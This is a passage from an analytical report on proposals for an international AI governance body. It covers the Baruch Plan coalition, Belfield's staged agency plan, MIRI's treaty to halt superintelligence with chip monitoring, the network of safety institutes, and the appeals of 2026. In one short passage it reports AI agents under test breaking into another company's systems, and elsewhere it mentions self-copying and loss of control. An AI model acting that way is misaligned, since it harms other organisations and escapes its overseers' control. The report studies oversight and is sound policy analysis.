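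The American precedent is similar in some ways. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia the next year. The Articles of Confederation could be changed only if all thirteen states agreed, but the convention decided that nine could bring the new constitution into force among themselves. Rhode Island, which had refused to send delegates, held out until 1790 but could not stop the others.

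However, the thirteen states already had a common congress, which endorsed the convention, and had just fought a war on the same side. Rhode Island was also too small to do well alone for long. The United States and China could do well outside an AI organisation of seven smaller states, and they would probably have the most dangerous systems.

The rule that the two powers must enter together is meant to keep the organisation from becoming one side's bloc, but it also lets either government keep the other out by refusing to join. Guerreschi would therefore remove the veto from the drafting but restore part of it when the organisation's most important members are due to join.

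The weighted votes also need more detail. Guerreschi's initiative proposed basing them on population and GDP but did not publish a formula with the call. If population and GDP each counted for half, China would have roughly 17 per cent of the world's votes, the United States 15 and India 11. Under a two-thirds rule, China and the United States would together hold about 32 per cent, just short of the share needed to block a decision.

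### What changed between versions of the call

The Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) was open for signature from 23 April to 1 July 2024. It lists forty individual signatories, including a former Italian defence minister, a former president of Apple, and Wallach. It calls for a "critical mass" of states to start the treaty process and relies heavily on the American example. It doesn't mention the Baruch Plan.

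In July the association merged the call's supporters into a new coalition, which six non-governmental groups announced on 10 September 2024. The coalition was named after the American plan for nuclear control, which was now its main inspiration. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* also made explicit that non-governmental groups would join first and states later. The goal was still a strong federal organisation.

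There is little sign that feedback caused these changes. People who signed the April call agreed with its text and promised to promote it, so it worked more as a petition than a consultation. Guerreschi had also built the June keynote around the Baruch Plan while the call was still collecting signatures. The new name made this existing inspiration more visible, perhaps because a proposal the United States had once made would more easily win support in Washington.

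In September 2024, the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* planned to hold its first full summit in Geneva that November. It aimed to have three to seven states join by December and at least 15 by November 2025. The two full-time volunteers who ran it reported meetings with ambassadors, mostly from Africa and Europe, and very preliminary talks with three of the top five AI companies. They did not name any state that had joined.

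### From an open assembly to private persuasion

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI got its first outside money in 2025, when it received $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February and $10,000 from an individual donor in October. In 2026 it reported another $45,000 grant from the fund. It spends about $7,500 a month, which pays for a full-time director and a part-time chief operating officer but no office. Its annual spending of about $90,000 is less than 2 per cent of the $5 million that Brookings recommends as a minimum for a new international body. Harris and Deb wanted tens of millions of dollars for their interim institution.

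Late in 2025 the coalition stopped trying to recruit a broad group of states and began what Guerreschi calls a "precision persuasion campaign", aimed at about a dozen people who might influence President Trump. The campaign's main product is a 356-page memo on how to approach each of them. The people targeted have included Vice President JD Vance, Pope Leo XIV and the heads of several AI companies.

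In October 2025 Guerreschi toured Silicon Valley and Washington and counted more than 85 contacts, 23 of them officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The coalition hoped that influential supporters would present the treaty to Trump before a meeting with Xi Jinping that it expected in April 2026. It sent an open letter to Trump in May and held a first round table in Washington in September. Because of what it learned there, it relaunched the programme as private consultations on a treaty led by the United States and China. This is the clearest case of feedback changing the coalition's plans, though it has given few details of what it learned.

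By late 2026 the coalition claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve people it now considers most important. It was seeking $30,000 for the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the following 18 months. It had ten non-governmental members, but no member state appears in its progress reports.

The new strategy contradicts the 2024 one, in which a few smaller states were supposed to go first and give the superpowers a reason to follow. The coalition now describes Trump as "the bottleneck", which comes close to conceding that the earlier strategy had failed. This is probably a more realistic view of who can stop a treaty, but it makes an initiative for open, democratic treaty-making depend on private access to a few powerful people.

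Guerreschi could reply that these people would only help to start negotiations, which governments would still have to conduct openly. But the method may reduce trust in the coalition. In an exchange with a reader about his *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty*, Guerreschi mentioned more than 170 pages of "psychological profiling". He also suggested that two allies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would be enough to win over the rest. An organisation that began this way would have to work hard to convince small states that it belonged to them too.

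### Two alliances and a dialogue among scientists

Two other groups have similar names. The International AI Governance Alliance, a project of the Center for Existential Safety, announced that it was registering as a non-profit in Geneva. It wanted to found an organisation that would coordinate AI research and share out the economic benefits. It also wanted to draft and enforce a binding treaty. It had spoken to 30 organisations and found "no consensus on what to do", though many leaned towards a multilateral agreement. Most thought this would be much more feasible after an AI disaster or a serious "warning shot".

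The alliance therefore called itself "Plan B". It supported "Plan A", a similar but slower effort by another group, which it did not name. The alliance wanted to be able to produce a vetted treaty very quickly if a crisis came. Having a text ready is a good idea because governments in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is available. But a treaty also needs negotiators who know the text and governments that trust whoever wrote it, and a new non-profit cannot arrange either quickly. The alliance asked for donations and signatures on a petition. It is unclear whether it is still active.

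The Global AI Governance Alliance grew out of the World Federalist Movement, which has campaigned for stronger world institutions since the 1940s. Before the alliance formed, the movement's Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI had published papers, invited outside speakers and planned proposals for the Global Digital Compact. The alliance, led by One World Trust chair Robert Whitfield, tries to unite scattered groups behind shared recommendations before they approach governments. Its current status is also uncertain.

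These campaigns draw on a small group of people. Wallach, who led the congress, and Nell Watson, who heads a European group on responsible AI, both signed Guerreschi's call and spoke to the federalists' working group. When several campaigns endorse the same idea, they may therefore be repeating the opinions of the same few dozen people.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a narrower task. Since 2023 they have brought together senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries, to agree on joint statements about the worst risks. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for an international body to connect national AI safety authorities but left it to governments to create one. Scientists can reach such agreements fairly easily because no government has to accept a duty or pay a contribution. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*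 page lists two grants for the Dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. This single donor has given them about four times what the Baruch Plan coalition reported in total.

| Initiative | Who began it | Main texts | Who was consulted | Money | States that joined | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Congress | Wallach and partners, 2018 | Proposal for a governance network | Over 100 advisers, 50 experts | Partners' support, one matching grant | None | Ended in 2021 |
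| Harnessing AI Risk, later the Baruch Plan coalition | Trustless Computing Association, 2023 | Open calls, 356-page memo | Advisers, diplomats, company staff | $70,000, plus a $45,000 grant | None known | Active, short of money |
| International AI Governance Alliance | Center for Existential Safety | Petition, planned treaty | 30 organisations | Donations, no total known | None known | Unclear |
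| Global AI Governance Alliance | Whitfield and World Federalists | Shared recommendations | Campaign and research groups | No total known | None known | Unclear |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior AI scientists, 2023 | Joint statements | Invited scientists | $450,000 from one foundation | Did not seek any | Funded in 2026 |

### Have governments used their ideas or people?

The strongest claim of influence concerns the UN's Advisory Body on AI. At the congress's first online session, the Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), Wallach said that ideas behind the Global Governance Network had contributed to an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation. That panel's work led to Guterres's plan for an advisory body, which Wallach thought looked "very similar" to the congress's proposal.

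The dates only partly support this. The UN panel finished in 2019, before the workshops of early 2020, so the Stanford proposal cannot have influenced it. Earlier versions of the idea may have influenced it, since Wallach and others had contributed to the panel's consultations. The Stanford proposal could also have reached the officials who drafted Guterres's plan later in 2020. But at the same online session, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, the UN official in charge of the plan, traced the plan to the UN panel and to wide consultations. She mentioned the congress as one of several governance initiatives and did not credit it with the idea.

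Ideas could also have moved in the other direction. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former executive director of the UN panel, told the audience at the congress's second session to lower its expectations of a UN treaty on AI. He suggested that the UN could bring neglected communities together and help spread evidence about the technology's effects. He became the UN's technology envoy in 2022 and now coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat. The UN's later choice of a panel and a dialogue fits his advice quite well, but he had worked on these questions at the UN before he advised the congress.

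Several of the 28 advisers listed by ICGAI later took UN roles on AI. Five are among the 39 people in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*: Gill, Virginia Dignum, Arisa Ema, Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng. A sixth, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the scientific panel.

That does not mean it helped them get those roles. Any group that invites the best-known people in a small field will later see some of them appointed to official committees. Gill sat on the Advisory Body as the UN's envoy, and Bengio had already won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The UN also took nominations from anyone, including the candidates themselves, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

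Evidence that governments used the Carnegie proposal is even weaker. An official at the United Nations University discussed the observatory in a 2024 book, which shows that someone close to the UN had read about it. UNESCO, which hosted one of the 2023 workshops, opened an observatory for AI ethics and governance in 2024, but it mostly assesses how well prepared countries are and does not keep the four registries. The UN panel's annual report is closer to what the Carnegie Council wanted, but Canada and France had proposed an AI version of the climate panel five years before the Council's proposal.

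No known UN resolution or treaty credits any of these groups with the design of an AI body. This is weak evidence against their influence, because diplomatic texts seldom credit anyone. Stronger evidence for it would be a negotiator's recollection of using a group's proposal, or a draft that adopted unusual wording from one, but neither has been found so far.

Outside AI, private groups have had more success, usually with a government's help. Five citizens of Geneva founded what became the Red Cross in 1863, and the Swiss government then called the conference that adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Guerreschi's preferred example is the coalition for the International Criminal Court, which helped to strengthen and promote a project that governments had already begun. By his account, the World Federalist Movement started the coalition with a small state, Trinidad and Tobago. The coalition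 formed in 1995. Trinidad and Tobago had asked the UN General Assembly to revive the idea of a court in 1989, and UN lawyers had finished a draft statute by 1994.

The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia. It can still try people from the countries that joined, and sometimes from others, but an AI organisation without the United States and China would have far less to regulate. None of the AI groups has yet found a government willing to put its proposal before other states, as Trinidad and Tobago did for the court. The congress came closest with the City of Prague, whose mayor cannot convene a treaty conference.

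## What staged plans have researchers written for a stronger body, and have events followed them?

To work around the lack of a government sponsor, two research plans start with steps that governments were already taking, or could take without a treaty, and build up to a body that can inspect data centres. One plan ends with an agency for the United States and its allies, and the other with a ban on superintelligence that the United States and China would run together.

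### Five phases to an International AI Agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, described the first route in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which is dated September 2024 and went online in July 2025. The proposed international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, check that companies and states follow them, and help poorer countries benefit from the technology. Belfield assumes that training a frontier model will keep requiring enormous computing power, which only five to ten companies could afford, so inspectors would know where to look. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if cheaper methods are enough.

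In phase 1, national AI safety institutes test the models of 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" had objected that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Belfield expects these tests to provide the missing evidence. In phase 2, the institutes build a network to share data, test models together and divide up research. In phase 3, governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards, starting with the level of risk at which a company must act.

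Phase 4, monitoring, starts with checking whether companies have published the documents they promised and comparing those documents with the institutes' findings. Later, cryptographic methods could show remotely whether chips are running an undeclared training job, without revealing its content. In phase 5, auditors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

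The paper gives no conditions for moving from one phase to the next, so the last column is inferred from what each phase is supposed to do.

| Phase | Who decides | What the next phase seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier evaluations | Institutes, with access from companies | Results that governments find useful |
| 2. Network of institutes | Institutes and their governments | Agreed ways of testing |
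| 3. Safeguards | Governments and companies at summits | Commitments precise enough to check |
| 4. Monitoring | Not specified | Chips with monitoring features, and consent to visits |
| 5. Trial audits | States that admit the auditors | No later phase |

Only phase 1 has a date, 2025, so it could end on time without having shown anything useful. Belfield also does not say what should happen if a phase fails. If governments never agreed on safeguards in phase 3, the monitors in phase 4 would have nothing to check except companies' own promises.

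Phase 5 also depends on the Secure Chips Agreement, another plan proposed in the same paper. The auditors are meant to check that nobody has tampered with monitoring features built into the chips, but chipmakers would first have to add those features, which happens in the agreement's third phase. Members of the agreement would track advanced chips and eventually refuse to sell them to countries that do not meet the agency's standards. Belfield thinks this would work because a few allied countries control the supply and chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. The threat could persuade a reluctant country to join, but it would not help if a phase stalled among the members themselves.

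None of the plan's five phases has governments negotiate a mandate, agree a budget or sign a treaty to found the agency. These steps delayed CERN and IPBES. Belfield says the institutes and the summits could eventually become the agency, probably without China, and that this may take decades. The IAEA is the model for this gradual approach. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, well over ten years after its founding.

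### Six stages to a halt

The second plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues draft a full treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

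An appendix sketches a hypothetical route by which governments might get there.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Joint declaration; pledge not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; early tracking of chips | US and Chinese leaders | None given |
| 2. Transparency | Secure hotlines; yearly confidential reports on major AI systems; advance notice of large training runs | The two governments, with voluntary reports from others | None given |
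| 3. Limits | Talks on the training ban; trials of methods for checking how chips are used | The two governments lead | None given |
| 4. Treaty | The ban and inspections take effect | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China | None given |
| 5. Research | Work on making superintelligence safe and on its social effects | Council and national institutions | Suggested tests of safety |
| 6. Superintelligence | Governments apply the solutions | Not specified | No later stage |

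The plan is most specific about when to lift the ban. The suggested conditions include a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI reliably pursue what people intend), agreement among experts that the field's methods work, and strong controls on misuse. For the first three stages, Scher and colleagues say only that more demanding steps can follow as political will increases. The United States and China could therefore exchange confidential reports for ten years without going further and still comply with the plan.

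The timetable for finding the world's AI chips would start when the treaty takes effect. Authorities would have to be monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 top-end chips on day 1, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, those with more than 100 by day 100, and those with more than 16 within two years.

Each deadline falls at roughly the time when a hidden cluster of the size it covers could finish a forbidden training run. The unit is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of these chips would need just under 12 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, a hundred would need about 117 days, and sixteen would need about two years.

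The timetable still has no conditions. It assumes that governments already track clusters of more than 1,000 chips and have trained inspectors and prepared secure sites. It does not specify whether the treaty should start late if they haven't, or what the parties should do if inspectors miss the day 10 target.

The plan includes detailed rules for suspected violations and withdrawal once the treaty is in force. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

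But a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Executive Council. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries' intelligence services check compliance independently and giving them all the data the treaty's technical staff collect.

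### The network of institutes

Belfield's second phase was already under way when the paper was written. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build a network, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy signed but were not among the founding members. The American government announced in September that Kenya would be the last founding member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

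Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The network's 2024 mission statement describes its members as technical organisations. They had no authority to negotiate for their governments.

The launch came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* fact sheet. That total includes only one year of a four-year Korean pledge. The money was for outside research and aid projects, not for running the network. The American share of $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the aid agency that the next administration shut down in 2025.

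Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore had already led one joint test by the institutes, using Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two more tests followed. One looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The other examined AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. The participant lists for both include every member except the United States, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* shows for the test of agents.

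However, the United States stayed in the network. It sent representatives to a meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian government. By then it had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name.

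The network made a similar change in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development. The change may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. Britain took over as coordinator.

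In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement on testing, such as stating the purpose of a test in advance and reporting results so that others can repeat them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five questions the members could not settle, including how much information to share and how to test whole AI systems and not just the models inside them. NIST, the American standards agency, also published the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

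Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document (International Network, 2026), on the automated testing of language models. This was 26 months after the Seoul statement. The document is mainly for independent testers, and the members plan to cover agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

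The network has a mission statement and a fixed list of members, but apparently no secretariat or budget of its own and no published voting rules. It would probably score 2 out of 5 for formalisation.

### The International AI Safety Report

Phase 3 of Belfield's plan requires governments to share a view of the risks. To help form one, Britain and the other governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science on advanced AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit six months later. The full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit and slightly behind schedule.

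The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give the report's chair, Bengio, unusual power. He chooses the writers. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus with the panel. If they can't, Bengio makes the final decision on scope and wording, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report can use research that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly, but it cannot recommend policies.

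Ireland used its right to dissent, and its representative objected that the general tone of the interim report was "excessively negative". Readers can see who disagreed and why, information that Tucker and colleagues found missing from the UN panel's first report.

The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026. Two shorter updates had followed the first edition, and the later one covered technical safeguards, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). More than 100 experts contributed to the new edition, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated panel members, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page listed 30 countries.

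The report still lacks a permanent home. In January 2025 Britain promised to supply the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirteen months later its institute was still running the secretariat. The process works well for now, but it depends on one government's budget and largely on one scientist.

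### How far the five phases have got

By December 2026, institutes had completed phase 1 in the narrow sense of testing the models Belfield had in mind. The British and American institutes examined models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, with the companies' permission. It is less clear whether the results persuaded governments to do more, and Belfield set no standard for judging this.

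Phase 2 is well advanced, though it was also the easiest phase to predict. Belfield says that if the institutes agree on the steps for a particular evaluation and then build them into their countries' regulations, they have in effect created an international standard. The institutes did the first part in their guidance of July 2026, but no member is known to have made that guidance compulsory.

Phase 3 has mostly stalled. In Seoul, governments planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), they "note" companies' safety commitments, which is weaker than adopting them. Paris produced no common thresholds, and none are known to have followed since. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's closing declaration.

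The French organisers had other ambitions for Paris. Belfield notes that the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, had called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. The fund resembles Current AI, which donors launched at the summit. The organisation with binding standards did not appear. (China's body has almost the same name but a different task.)

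Only the weakest form of phase 4 exists, and the network does not run it. The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima process shows whether a company has reported, but not whether the report is true. There is no known international trial of remote monitoring, and no sign of phase 5.

Events have followed the plan up to the point where governments would have had to limit what companies do. The first two phases required friendly institutes to test and meet, which most of the institutes wanted to do anyway. It is hard to say that these phases have brought phase 3 closer.

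### Two reports instead of one ladder

A third proposal has no phases. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a private workshop on how the world should assess AI's risks. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) draws on that workshop and recommends two separate reports. Belfield was one of the 24 authors, though they did not all endorse every point.

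Pouget and colleagues argued that a report needs many governments behind it to be politically useful, but that involving them makes it slower and gives each a chance to soften the findings. They thought a narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries that care more about getting access to the technology, while a broad one might obscure the most serious risks. They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad assessment every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the climate panel. Independent scientists would write a faster annual report on advanced AI alone.

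The researchers compared three possible hosts for the annual report. The network of institutes had the technical connections but too few members. The OECD had the best record of producing such reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent and inclusive but had less reliable funding. The researchers also thought Britain might have to keep the existing report going until a new host was ready, and Britain has done so.

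Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN report led by scientists would dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement. The UN then chose almost that design. Its scientific panel covers a wide range of subjects, and scientists write its annual report without government approval. The American vote against the panel gives some support to the worry about legitimacy.

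Pouget and colleagues' doubt that the UN could do quick, narrow work looks weaker after September 2026, when the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a short brief on a single case, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested special reports on timely topics.

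Two reports now exist, as Pouget and colleagues recommended, but both are annual and Bengio leads or co-leads each. The researchers favoured sharing some experts so that the reports would not contradict each other needlessly. However, a government that distrusts one report has less reason to treat the other as a second opinion, because Bengio helps lead both.

### Do voluntary steps get in the way?

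Both staged plans face the objection that the early steps may replace the later ones. As with framework conventions, ministers can point to the existing network, summit and annual report, and to each year of testing and talks, as progress without having to explain why the binding stage has not begun. The institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which gives them a reason not to press for rules the companies dislike.

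Scher and colleagues raise a version of this objection to voluntary chip registration. They doubt it could work, because some owners would refuse and because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also argue that delay would make limits on computing harder to enforce. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²³ to keep out the same models, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

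Yet they also propose voluntary steps for the early stages. They argue that arms control agreements have usually grown out of modest exchanges of information, which governments can begin before they are ready for a ban. Belfield similarly argues from the IAEA's early inspections that people have to learn how to check something before a treaty can require it, and that they need some experience of the other side keeping its word.

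The network's record supports the part about skills. If two institutes can get different results from the same model because of small choices in method, a treaty that banned models above a certain score would fail over disputes about scoring. Writing the treaty first would therefore have been a mistake. Three joint tests and an agreed guide have made such disputes less likely, at least for the automated testing of language models.

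There is much less evidence that the network has built trust. Nearly all of its members were already American allies or close partners, and membership has not grown since the launch. China, whose cooperation a binding agreement would need most, is not a member. Even within this group, the United States is not among the participants in two of the three tests. The members may well trust one another's engineers more than they did in 2024, but a lack of that trust was never the main obstacle to a treaty.

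There is also little evidence that the network displaced anything stronger. No binding agreement on frontier AI was close to being signed in 2024 or 2025, and the Trump administration would almost certainly have rejected one. The network has not ended demand for something stronger either. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

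The objection is right that both plans as written have a real fault. They set no conditions or deadlines for the early phases, so there is no agreed point at which anyone has to admit that a voluntary step has failed. Governments missed their own target for risk thresholds in Paris, and nothing happened. In Seoul, they could have decided to move the question to formal treaty talks if the summits produced no agreement on thresholds by a set date. They would have given up nothing at the time, and the deadline would have shown fairly early whether the institutes' work was leading to binding rules.

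## Is there time to consult before founding a body for frontier AI?

In 2026 OpenAI, the leaders of twenty countries and about 400 scientists each asked for an international body for frontier AI. They all considered it urgent but said little about whom governments should consult first. People who favour speed point to two bodies that a few governments set up in months, the International Energy Agency in 1974 and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Others worry that a body designed in a hurry will get the job wrong, or that the countries it left out will ignore it.

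### The Call for AI Red Lines

The oldest of the current appeals, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The organisers gave examples, such as AI control over nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. They suggested that an impartial technical body modelled on the IAEA could check compliance.

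The organisers allowed for consultation. States could endorse some initial red lines at the Indian AI summit in February 2026. The Geneva Dialogue could then consult scientists, civil society and industry, and record a fuller list in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open negotiations on a treaty. Even if every step had gone well, talks would only have been starting when the signatories wanted an agreement to be in place.

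Very little of this happened. No government is known to have opened treaty negotiations by early December, and the co-chairs in Geneva left red lines out of their points of convergence. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that participants at every workshop named the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. That list would be a useful start on a mandate, although people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already agree that some are needed.

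### What the appeals of 2026 asked for

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate action on AI, with one goal being to slow frontier development when necessary so that safety work could keep pace. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that slowing AI down worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treats both as appeals for a watchdog, but the words it quotes from Anthropic are about a slowdown, not an institution. In Gizmodo's account, OpenAI did not say how the organisation would be founded. The companies have a commercial reason to want one, since a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

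Governments followed on 21 September, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

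The word "explore" commits nobody to anything, and the reference to existing mechanisms allows a government that doesn't want a new body to sign. The appeal leaves the exploring to the UN's 193 members and doesn't set a deadline, name a forum or specify whom to consult.

The call began with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some news reports counted 21 or 22 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Kazakhstan's president also signed, two months after his country signed the treaty for China's WAICO. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

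On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a narrower body. According to the broadcaster CNA, it would set standards for containing AI systems capable of advanced cyberattacks, keep a registry of significant security incidents, and eventually make that registry public. The scientists said developers should adopt strict containment immediately, and at first keep frontier models cut off from outside networks, while governments work on formal oversight.

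The scientists thought voluntary promises were not enough. At the White House a month earlier, six American companies had signed a safety accord with no formal means of enforcement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter and blames the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering. If he is right, containment standards would still be useful, but there would be less reason to found a body that can slow development.

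### More signatures, weaker proposals

The Finnish and Norwegian appeal gained support quickly. Nine more countries had signed by late October, though the United States and China had not, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). France seems to be among the newcomers, since a press release from a Finnish party's parliamentary group, Perussuomalaisten eduskuntaryhmä's *Ministeri Ranne tekoälyn turvallisuutta edistävässä YK:n huippukokouksessa* (2026), mentions the French prime minister among nearly 40 leaders who had joined.

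Leaders from 31 countries attended an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held on 28 October, five weeks after the appeal. Støre reported a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested states would now look for ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. The new institution was one subject these experts might discuss.

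In mid-September, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested a board for AI like the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 colleagues on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would evaluate AI models before their release. No government has announced its creation.

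France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, failed to get the group's commitment even to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings to seek commitments. The United States would not join the other six in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. A White House official called the plan vague and expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy. France therefore published a summary in its own name on 20 October that mentions the high-level group only as something to consider. Le Hénanff intends to try again in December.

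In November President Emmanuel Macron appealed directly to AI companies. On the 9th, six countries and ten AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call does not create a body, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

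Carney also raised AI with President Xi Jinping on 17 November. In its account of the meeting, the Canadian government mentioned stronger cooperation but gave no mechanism or date, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

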